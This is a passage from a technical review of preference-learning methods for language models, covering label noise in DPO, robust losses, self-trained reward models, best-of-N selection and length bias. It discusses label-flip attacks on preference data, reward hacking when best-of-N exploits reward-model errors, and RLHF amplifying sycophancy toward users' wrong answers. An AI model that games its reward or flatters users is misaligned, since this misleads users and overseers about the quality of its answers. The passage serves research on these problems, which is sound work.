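A fall of 1.2 in one round requires the reward model to make errors that repeat from prompt to prompt. If its scores were independently random for every response, the effects of the resulting labels would mostly cancel and leave the policy roughly where it was.

A reward model can easily make such errors, because it applies what it has learned to every response. Suppose that direct answers beat evasive ones 60% of the time, and that 500 seed pairs compare the two. Without flips, evasive answers would almost never win the majority of those pairs. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the expected share for direct answers drops to 54%, and evasive ones win the majority by chance about one time in thirty. At $\varepsilon=0.45$, the expected share is 51%, and evasive answers win the majority nearly one time in three. A reward model learns about many traits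 at once, so at that flip rate it would probably get a good number of them backwards.

The loop then amplifies small errors in the labels. If evasive answers score even slightly higher, other things being equal, they are preferred in every comparison, so a 51 to 49 split in the seed labels becomes 100 to 0 in the first round's labels. Offline DPO trains directly on the seed labels, so the opposing updates nearly cancel and the policy barely changes, which is consistent with its gain of 0.14.

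Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses adds to the problem. If the reward model's scores follow a normal distribution, those two are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two responses chosen at random. The wider gap gives clearer examples of good and bad answers if the reward model is accurate, but it also makes any fault in the model's scoring more pronounced in the training pairs.

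Zhang and colleagues also blame the use of hard labels from an inaccurate reward model, but they did not examine which traits the model had learned to reward, so the reversed traits are a likely but untested mechanism. Zhu and colleagues prevented most of the later damage by keeping the judge frozen, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the judge was frozen throughout and one round still did most of the harm.

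### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If developers know roughly how many labels are wrong, they can build that number into the loss. Write $\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a recorded label and $\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss if that label were reversed. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w).$$

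This applies SPA's label smoothing to every pair, not just the doubtful ones. Limiting the policy's confidence to about $1-\varepsilon$ keeps it from fully fitting wrong labels but also restricts how much it learns from correct ones.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

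For two responses with implicit rewards of 2 and 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is flipped. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon=0.3$, the robust loss is −0.44 for the correct label and 2.06 for the flipped one. The average of these two values, weighted 70% and 30%, is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label. The same holds for any pair and any flip rate below one half, so the robust loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

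The correction increases variance. In this example a flip changes the ordinary loss by 1.0 but the robust loss by 2.5, and at $\varepsilon=0.45$ by 10. The correction removes the bias without restoring the lost information, so it still needs the extra labels. It also makes each pair push the policy harder. In ordinary DPO, this push fades to zero as the policy comes to agree with the label. Robust DPO adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to it, or 0.75 at $\varepsilon=0.3$, for flipped and correct labels alike. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the policy moves faster in the right direction on average, but it can still fit a particular flipped pair ever more closely.

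Zhang and colleagues tested both corrections on their seed data, with these gains in golden reward:

| Method | No added flips | $\varepsilon=0.3$ | $\varepsilon=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Robust DPO | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Both losses used a flip-rate setting of 0.3, chosen to match the disagreement already present in the labels. But the Bradley–Terry model, and therefore ordinary DPO, already allows for that disagreement. With no added flips, the correct setting was zero, which reduces both losses to DPO. The unnecessary correction may explain why both scored lower than DPO. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the setting happened to match the added flips, and robust DPO beat DPO and roughly equalled three self-labelled rounds. At $\varepsilon=0.45$, the setting was too low. The experiment is therefore a fair test of robust DPO at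 only one of its three flip rates.

Chowdhury and colleagues had better results at $\varepsilon=0.4$ on an easier task, in which GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with clear differences in sentiment. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 when some were flipped, while robust DPO scored 0.99 despite the flips. By the calculation above, the dataset with flipped labels was equivalent to about 400 clean pairs, which was apparently enough for this task.

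Conservative DPO scored 0.83 in that test, below ordinary DPO. It also scored below ordinary DPO at every flip rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But when Chowdhury and colleagues trained an explicit reward model, the same smoothing raised the final policy's score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it from 0.78 to 0.94. Smoothing may work less well in DPO because the policy's confidence in its labels also determines how far it moves from the SFT model, so limiting that confidence also limits how far the policy moves. A reward model can give smaller gaps between scores and still rank the responses correctly.

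Both losses assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a flip depends on the pair, and proposes a loss that estimates it for each pair instead of using a single $\varepsilon$. An attacker would choose which labels to flip even more selectively. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) ranks pairs by how much a flip could change training, which depends on how different the two responses' features are, and discards the highest-ranked ones. Defenders can calculate this ranking without knowing which labels are false, because a flip reverses the direction of the difference but not its size. But the discarded pairs may include informative, correctly labelled ones, so the defence introduces error even when nobody has attacked the data.

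### Training on probabilities instead of winners

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which doesn't show whether a response won narrowly or easily. DPO treats both cases alike and can become overconfident. In *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called d-DPO, which first trains an explicit reward model and then fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to that model's gaps.

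Their own method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), also begins by training an explicit reward model, the teacher, on the seed pairs. The teacher then gives a probability $\hat p$ that the recorded winner of each pair is really the better response, and the policy trains on

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DP3O}}=-\big[\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p\big]\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)-(1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log p_\theta(y_l\succ y_w\mid x).$$

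At $\alpha=1$ this method is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha=0$ the policy learns only from the teacher's probabilities. Conservative DPO softens every label by the same amount, but here the amount depends on the teacher's probability for each pair. If the teacher gives the recorded winner a 95% chance of being better, the label barely changes. If the teacher gives it a 40% chance and $\alpha=0$, training slightly favours the recorded loser.

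DP3O gained 1.39 without added flips, 1.13 at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 0.21 at $\varepsilon=0.45$. It beat every other offline method in all three settings, but these are single runs, and only its lead at $\varepsilon=0.3$ is large enough to take seriously, since d-DPO gained 1.33, 0.91 and 0.16. Three rounds of iterative DPO gained more without added flips, 1.71, but took 2.67 hours of training compared with 1.55 for DP3O.

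At $\varepsilon=0.45$, DP3O ended at 0.21 and iterative DPO at −1.50, although both rely on an explicit reward model trained on the same flipped labels. A reward model that has learned little should give probabilities close to one half. DP3O trains on these probabilities, which barely moves the policy, whereas iterative DPO picks a winner and discards the uncertainty. But DP3O also trains on the seed responses and not on new ones, which may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by using soft probabilities in the self-labelled rounds. Without added flips, this raised the average win rate against the SFT model's responses and the dataset's preferred ones from 72.69% to 74.25%. They do not report the same test at $\varepsilon=0.45$, which would show whether soft labels can prevent iterative DPO's collapse.

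In theory, DP3O makes a tradeoff between variance and bias. For a pair whose better response should win 73% of the time, the DPO loss with a single label is 0.31 if the label favors the better response and 1.31 if it favors the other. With the true probability as the target, the loss is always 0.58, the average of those two values weighted by how often each label occurs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the variance of the training loss is never higher with exact probabilities than with single labels.

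Their bound on the policy's error includes a term proportional to $1-\alpha$ times the teacher's error, because a real teacher is not exact. Flipped labels make that error systematic. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, a teacher that fits its data perfectly would give the better response a 59% chance of being preferred instead of 73%, and more labels of the same kind would not change this. The teacher still ranks the pair correctly, so the policy learns the right preference, but too weakly. The proof also assumes a fixed teacher, although in practice the teacher and policy learn from the same pairs and can share random errors.

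The method also works reasonably well when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In a test where a prompted language model defined the true preferences, an explicit reward model predicted them with 82.4% accuracy, and the resulting policy beat the reference policy in 77.1% of comparisons. With a prompted Gemma-2B as the teacher, accuracy fell to 52.2% and the win rate to 70.4%.

### Explicit and implicit judges trained on the same pairs

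Zhang and colleagues argue that iterative DPO works partly because it has an explicit reward model, not only because it trains on fresh responses. When they replaced that model with the policy's implicit reward, again without added flips, the average win rate after three rounds dropped from 72.69% to 66.76%. DP3O also did worse with an implicit teacher.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues had already compared explicit and implicit rewards on equal data, using three models and three random seeds. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, effectively a tie. On pairs from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised Gemma-2B's length-controlled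 win rate from 10.09% to 13.86% with explicit-reward labels and to 11.13% with implicit-reward labels. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) also reports lower accuracy for the implicit reward on summaries, across three model sizes and four random seeds, even though both were trained on the pairs in the same order.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found evidence against the idea that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also learn to write good responses. They used a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, although the underlying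 language model could not produce a single correct route.

Razin and colleagues attribute the problem to implicit reward models' reliance on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's specific tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so making one word more likely can make its synonym less likely. In a controlled test, they trained both kinds of model to favour four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. On paraphrases of those sentences, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

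SPA's implicit reward outperformed the explicit model PairRM, but Kim and colleagues updated only SPA's judge, and the two judges had learned from different data. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on general conversations and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit reward did as well or better, so the explicit form is not better under every kind of shift between training and test data. Training an explicit reward model on SPA's 2,000 seed pairs, with one version kept fixed and another retrained each round, would separate the effect of updating the judge from the effect of its form.

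An implicit judge also absorbs wrong labels much more readily than an explicit one trained with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones and trained both kinds of judge on Pythia 1.4B for three passes over the data. The implicit judge memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on genuine preferences rose. The explicit judge's loss stayed close to that of guessing on both the random labels and the genuine preferences. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 103 million parameters in the implicit judge and 2,000 in the explicit one. But both judges sit on the same network of over a billion parameters, so the explicit judge could probably memorise the labels too with longer or faster training.

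## Reward models that label their own training data

Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model once and kept it fixed while the policy changed. A reward model can also keep learning after the human labels run out, by labelling new pairs and training on them. This is an old technique called self-training, in which a teacher model learns from labelled data and assigns pseudo-labels to unlabelled data, and a student model learns from both. No outside judgement enters the process, so it isn't obvious why the student should end up better than the teacher, and in the simplest version it doesn't.

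### The best and worst of 64 responses

In *West-of-N* (the name combines "worst-of-N" and "best-of-N"), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version and a more selective one on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts and human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They trained a teacher reward model on half of the comparisons and kept only the posts from the other half. The SFT model wrote 64 summaries of each of these posts, and the teacher picked the best and the worst in a knockout tournament to form a new training pair. They then trained a student reward model on equal numbers of human and new pairs.

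The table gives each student's accuracy on held-out human comparisons and its best-of-64 win rate. For the win rate, the student scores 64 responses from the SFT model, and a separate preference model trained on held-out human labels compares the highest-scoring one with a single response from the SFT model.

| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
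| The same, plus self-training on two responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best of 64 against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best of 64 against worst of 64 (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training, in which the teacher labels two random responses to each post, made the student slightly worse. The teacher's labels differ from more than a quarter of the human labels, and the student learns the wrong labels along with the right ones. Training on the best and worst of 64 responses raised accuracy by 1.6 points and the win rate by 5.2. Across their datasets, Pace and colleagues found that this method helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, or more.

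Part of the accuracy gain comes from the teacher comparing two responses side by side, while the student must score each one alone because reinforcement learning needs a score for a single response. Side-by-side judges can be more accurate than single-response scorers trained on the same data. This teacher's accuracy on TL;DR was 72.5%, and the student reached the same figure. On human pairs, the student may therefore have learned only what the teacher had already learned from the same labels.

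The win rate probably also rose because the new summaries are closer to the responses the reward model will have to score. The summaries in the human dataset are orders of magnitude less likely under the SFT model, so a reward model trained only on them learns little about such responses. When Pace and colleagues paired the best response with a random one, accuracy on human pairs fell by 1.4 points but the win rate rose by 1.8.

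The same split appeared in later rounds, which used the latest reward model as the next teacher and sampled responses from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The later reward models lost some of the accuracy gained on human pairs but picked still better responses from the policy's own output. Accuracy on old pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a self-trained reward model will perform in later rounds. The win rate is also an imperfect measure, because the preference model used to calculate it learned from the same kind of labels, and a bias shared by all the labellers would also raise the win rate.

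The quality of the seed data still affected how much self-training helped. Pace and colleagues tested their self-training method, West-of-N, starting from six datasets, some labeled by people and others by language models. It helped on all six, but the gains were smaller when the starting labels were noisier, as in Anthropic's Helpful data, where the teacher model was right only 66.9% of the time.

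Discarding the new pairs the teacher was least confident about further improved both accuracy and win rate. Discarding the pairs the policy was least likely to write gave a smaller gain in accuracy but a higher win rate. Earlier researchers had found that filtering human labels by confidence made a reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that a human label on a close pair, even if noisy, still carries information about what people want, whereas a teacher's label on such a pair is only a guess. Human data is also scarcer, so discarding any of it does more harm.

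### Why pairs far apart in score get better labels

A simple calculation shows how much the selection can help. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, and the score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. The reward model then ranks two random responses correctly about 70% of the time, close to the accuracies in the table. But the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses differ in score by 4.7 standard deviations on average, about four times as much as two random responses. Error alone rarely produces so wide a gap, so the label is right about 99% of the time.

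Real reward models follow the same trend, though less neatly. When Pace and colleagues had GPT-4 check the reward model's labels, the labels' accuracy rose with the number of responses and overtook that of high-confidence human labels.

Choosing the best and worst of 64 responses also magnifies the model's errors, as with Zhang and colleagues' best and worst of eight. With a correlation of 0.6 between score and true quality, error accounts for 64% of the variance in score, so the two responses differ by about 2.8 standard deviations in true quality and 3.8 in error. If the errors follow a recognisable trait, such as a confident tone, the student can learn to reward that trait even though nearly every label is correct.

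Extreme pairs have a drawback even when the labeller never makes a mistake. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse this ideal case and show that a larger pool widens the gap within each pair, which makes each comparison more informative. But a larger pool also leaves fewer comparisons involving middling responses, which makes it harder to place all the responses on a single scale. Pukdee et al. recommend large pools when labels are scarce, and smaller ones when labels are cheap and data is plentiful.

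### A guarantee and its conditions

Pace and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Let $P_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the teacher's estimate of the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the true probability. Suppose that

$$\left|P_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)-P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every prompt and every pair of responses. Here $\varepsilon$ is the teacher's largest error, not the flip rate. The theorem states that, as the number of responses $N$ grows without limit, the label on the chosen pair is right with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$.

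The proof takes one line. Let $(a,b)$ be the pair that the teacher chooses, with $a$ as the winner, and let $(c,d)$ be any other pair from the same pool. Then

$$P^*(a\succ b)\;\ge\;P_\theta(a\succ b)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P_\theta(c\succ d)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P^*(c\succ d)-2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps apply the error bound, and the middle step holds because the teacher chose the pair with the highest estimated probability. With unlimited sampling, the pool eventually contains every pair the policy can write. If people would prefer $c$ to $d$ with near certainty for some pair in the pool, the right-hand side comes as close as we like to $1-2\varepsilon$.

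If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the pool contains a pair that people would always order the same way, the teacher gives that order a probability of at least 0.9. It may choose a different pair, but only if it gives that pair's label a probability of at least 0.9. Since its estimate can be 0.1 too high, people would agree with the label at least 80% of the time.

The error bound is demanding because it must hold for every pair. Test accuracy is an average, so it is a poor guide to the largest error. A teacher could be within 0.02 of the truth on almost every pair and still be off by 0.6 on a garbled response that happens to score well. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee is already no better than a coin flip when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.25. The garbled response may be rare, but unlimited sampling would eventually produce it, and the teacher would then choose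 it for its high score.

The proof also assumes that some pair has a nearly certain winner. This is reasonable if the policy sometimes writes nonsense. But if all its summaries of a short post are similar, labellers might prefer the best to the worst only 65% of the time, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the guarantee falls to 45%.

The same three steps work for a finite pool if $\varepsilon$ is the teacher's largest error on pairs in that pool. The label is then correct with probability at least that of the clearest true preference in the pool, minus $2\varepsilon$. Neither quantity can shrink as the pool grows, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether 64 responses are better than 8. Pace and colleagues expected that selecting from a large enough pool would start to exploit the teacher's errors, but they saw no sign of this with up to 64 responses.

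### False positives in large pools

Other work gives reasons to expect problems eventually. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that choosing the best of many responses with an imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the chosen responses score well because of the model's errors rather than their quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to the method when $N$, the number of responses, is well tuned, but confirms that it is still vulnerable to reward hacking.

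Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, make a related argument about mathematics, where a program labels a response by checking its final answer. Suppose that the policy solves a problem correctly with probability $\alpha$, and that the program wrongly passes a share $f$ of its failed attempts. Among the responses that pass, the share of false positives is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)f}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)f}.$$

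With $f=5\%$, the share of false positives is about 5% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, but 49% for one that it solves 5% of the time. The number of samples does not appear in the formula, but it matters because a problem can enter the training set only if at least one response passes, and a larger pool lets in harder problems. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts needed to get one pass. Their proof assumes no prior knowledge of $\alpha$. Each further failure makes a low $\alpha$ more likely, which raises the expected share of false positives.

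To test this, they had Qwen3-8B write up to eight responses to each problem and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematicians with doctorates then re-marked 100 passing responses from each group. The mathematicians rejected 28% of the responses to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. With samples of this size, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. The mathematicians also rejected right answers with unsound reasoning, so these figures are not rates of wrong answers.

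False positives did not reliably make the trained policy worse, though. Increasing the pool from 2 to 16 lowered average accuracy from 21.7% to 20.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 56.7% to 57.8% for Qwen3-4B. With 5,000 training pairs at every pool size, Llama's accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4%.

Rao and colleagues also replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". With 16 samples, at least one response matched the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two samples. After four rounds, however, the policy trained with 16 samples was more accurate, at 19.1% against 12.7%. Drawing fewer samples lets in fewer false positives but also gives the policy fewer correct solutions to learn from.

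West-of-N makes one pair from every prompt, whatever the size of the response pool, so this mechanism does not carry over to it directly. A larger pool cannot add harder prompts, but it can still include responses that exploit the teacher's errors. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the best and worst responses in the same way, using a ready-made reward model, and trained policies on the pairs with DPO. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve the policy and sometimes made it worse.

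The rejected response seemed to cause the problem. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing a winner two standard deviations above the average score and a loser two below it, instead of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, raised the length-controlled win rate by about 3 points, to 48.18%. With the loser held at that level, higher-scoring winners produced better policies, which suggests that false positives among the top scores were not the main problem. Xiao and colleagues suspect that DPO overfits to pairs with the widest gaps, since these gave the lowest training loss. The pool of 64 responses that worked well for Pace and colleagues' reward models may be too large for training a policy directly.

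### Starting from 15% of the labels

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, started with human labels for only 15% of the pairs set aside for reward modelling and used the other 85% without their labels. Unlike West-of-N, this method trains the reward model without newly written responses, so it tests what self-labelling can do without on-policy data.

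The reward model first learns from the seed labels and gives every unlabelled response a probability of being good. What it trains on next depends on its "learning status":

1. If enough pairs have one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, it trains on those pairs. On Anthropic's HH data, "enough" means about 600.
2. If not, it looks for pairs whose two probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses seem good or both seem bad, and trains on pairs with a large gap.
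3. If too few pairs pass either test, training stops.

Each new loop adds its pairs to those from earlier loops. Huang and colleagues describe the first kind of pair as easy and the second as hard, since telling two good answers apart takes finer judgement. Their thresholds fit this description poorly, because a pair at 0.56 and 0.44 counts as easy with a gap of only 0.12, while a hard pair needs a gap of 0.3. They tried stricter values for all three thresholds and found that the loosest values worked most consistently.

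The table shows accuracy with the seed labels and then after self-training, with the result of training on all the labels in brackets.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (helpful part) | 56.9 → 68.6 (70.5) | 56.0 → 68.1 (68.0) | 59.5 → 70.3 (71.1) |
| Summaries | 58.0 → 68.4 (68.6) | 55.8 → 65.5 (63.6) | 63.2 → 69.2 (71.3) |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 → 74.5 (73.9) | 61.4 → 70.0 (71.3) | 66.5 → 72.7 (74.5) |
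| Stack Overflow | 69.0 → 70.8 (69.0) | 68.8 → 70.1 (70.4) | 65.1 → 69.2 (68.7) |

The self-trained models improved on the seed models by an average of 7.88 percentage points, finishing an average of 0.3 points behind the models trained on all the labels. They beat the fully labeled models in five of the twelve cases: Mistral on HH and on summaries, Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, and both Llama models on Stack Overflow. The Stack Overflow results are weak evidence on whether self-training can replace labels, because that dataset is so large that Llama 3 did no better with all the labels than with 15% of them.

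Gains of ten points or more from a model's own labels are surprisingly large compared with the 1.6 points from West-of-N, especially as some seed models were right only 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' policy collapsed when they flipped 45% of the seed labels, but the seed labels here were as good as the rest of the dataset, only fewer. The seed models may also have been undertrained. Pace and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the human data adds about one point of accuracy. By that estimate, going from 15% to 100% of the data would add less than three points, but on HH it added 12 to 14. If the seed models were undertrained, further training on any mostly correct labels would have helped, and some of the gain would have little to do with self-labelling. Training a seed model for just as many steps on the seed labels alone would settle this.

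The 15% figure also leaves out some human judgement. Before any reward modelling, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses from another 30% of the dataset. Counting those, the method used about 40% of the preference labels, compared with 95% for the models trained on everything. Increasing the seed labels beyond 15% also helped. On HH, Llama 3 reached 68.56% with self-training from 15% of the labels and 71.83% from 60%. With all the labels and no self-training, it reached 70.45%.

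The first loop produced most of the improvement, adding 4.54 points on average. The second loop, which again used easy pairs, added the least and lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Accuracy rose again in the third loop, when the method switched to the other kind of pair.

That drop matters for the paper's theorem that accuracy never falls from one loop to the next. The theorem assumes that the seed model and its confident labels are each right more than half the time. But labels that are 55% correct can easily make a model worse if it is already right 70% of the time. The proof states that retraining on confident labels preserves or improves accuracy, which is the claim to be proved. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a rigorous analysis.

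More recent methods add checks on the pseudo-labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) discards any label whose probability falls below a threshold, and *ConsistRM* (2026) uses the average of the labels a pair receives across iterations. Averaging can correct a label that keeps changing, but not a mistake the model makes every time. *PerSPL* (2026) relies more on the seed data. It keeps the labelled seed pairs in every iteration, restarts the reward model from random values each time, and measures confidence against those pairs alone. This prevents the reward model's own labels from directly inflating its confidence, but errors in the seed labels still distort the measurement.

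## Systematic biases in the starting data: response length and planted traits

A consistent bias in the seed data, such as a preference for long answers or for agreeing with the user, does not average out as labels accumulate, as random label flips do. Each round in which the model labels its own outputs can also produce more of whatever the labeller favours.

### Why more labels do not average out a bias

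Take two equally good responses, one more reassuring than the other. Random flips leave the labels split 50–50, whatever the flip rate. Now suppose that a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, who choose the reassuring response 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use these figures as an illustration, not a measurement. The share of labels that favour the reassuring response becomes

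$$\bar p = 0.50 + 0.20\times 0.15 = 0.53.$$

With 100 labels, a sampling error of about 5 points hides the shift, but with 10,000 the error falls to half a point and a reward model can learn the shift precisely.

To fit a 53% preference, the reward model must score the reassuring response 0.12 higher than the other. Fully optimising reward under the KL penalty then multiplies the odds of the reassuring response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ that is a factor of 3.3, so a policy that initially gave the two responses equally often ends up giving the reassuring one 77% of the time.

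Later rounds can repeat the multiplication if the reward model stays the same but each round measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. The odds then grow by a factor of 3.3 each round, and the share reaches 97% after three rounds. If every round measures the penalty from the original policy, the share stays at 77%. Extra rounds help because real differences in quality grow in the same way.

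Whether a trait grows also depends on how often the policy shows it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a starting policy that shows a trait in a share $p$ of its responses to a prompt. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with and without the trait, and $Z$ the average over all responses. Full optimisation changes the share by

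$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

The trait becomes more common if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$ and less common otherwise. A policy that almost never shows the trait changes little unless the reward gap is very large.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Using the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

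Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the trait from spreading, which is to subtract $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing response whenever that amount is positive. This correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Length is easier to detect, since a program can count characters.

### The length gap in DICE

Chen and colleagues call their loop DICE, for self-alignment with DPO implicit rewards. They started from two models that had already had DPO on UltraFeedback: Zephyr, with seven billion parameters, and a version of Llama-3 with eight billion. In each round, the current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a training pair. The score of a response $y$ is

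$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy at the start of round $t$, $\pi_{t-2}$ is its predecessor (the SFT model in the first round) and $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. A search over $\alpha$ finds the value that brings the average difference in length between winners and losers closest to zero. A set share of seed pairs then joins the new ones, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay, and DPO trains $\pi_{t-1}$ on the mixture with $\pi_{t-1}$ itself as the reference.

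Without a length penalty, the winning responses in Zephyr's first-round pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a penalty of $\alpha=0.023$, which subtracts 2.3 points of reward for every extra 100 characters, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

Chen and colleagues suggest that such a bias probably comes from annotators who favour verbose answers, but their seed data can explain only part of it. They describe winners and losers in UltraFeedback as almost balanced in length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that UltraFeedback's preferred responses averaged 198 words and the others 175, a much smaller gap than 1,031 characters. Choosing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 responses widens any gap, by a factor of about three if scores follow a normal distribution.

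The implicit reward probably adds a length bias of its own. For responses the policy wrote, the average log-ratio of policy to reference is the KL divergence between them, which can't be negative and on average grows with each token. A longer response therefore tends to get more implicit reward even if the extra length doesn't improve it. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) likewise treats reliance on length as a flaw of DPO itself. When Chen and colleagues prompted the model to grade responses instead, the best length penalty was zero, so the gap does not come from the responses alone.

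An explicit reward model does not prevent length bias. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that by the third round of iterative DPO without a length penalty, responses averaged about 5,600 characters, roughly three times the length of GPT-4's, and some of the text was meaningless repetition. The length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate.

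### What the penalty achieved

Zephyr began with a length-controlled win rate of 12.69%. The table shows what one round of DICE did to it under different settings.

| Seed pairs in the mixture | Penalty $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
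| Half | 0 | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half | 0.046 | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

Without the penalty or replay, the round added only 0.6 points. The penalty alone added another 5.6 points, but doubling it produced short answers and lost most of that gain. Putting a length penalty in the DPO loss instead of the labels reached at most 16.30%.

A length penalty does not always help. Kim and colleagues found that it lowered SPA's length-controlled win rate. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applied a length penalty to four rounds labelled by PairRM, and the win rate fell from 13.13% to 12.19% while answers shortened by only 20 characters. Both loops chose between two responses per prompt. A penalty may have more length bias to correct when the labeller picks the best and worst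 of 16 responses.

Balancing the lengths also brings an outside judgement into a loop that otherwise has none, because the developers decided that preferred responses should not be longer than rejected ones. That assumption will be wrong for prompts that need a long answer. To balance flattery or false confidence, developers would first have to decide what to measure.

Two rounds with both the penalty and replay raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.69% to 20.71% and Llama-3's from 18.20% to 27.55%. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the replay share by their results on this same benchmark, which inflates the figures. But both models also improved on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, where Zephyr's score rose from 10.17% to 18.45% and Llama-3's from 22.32% to 39.13%.

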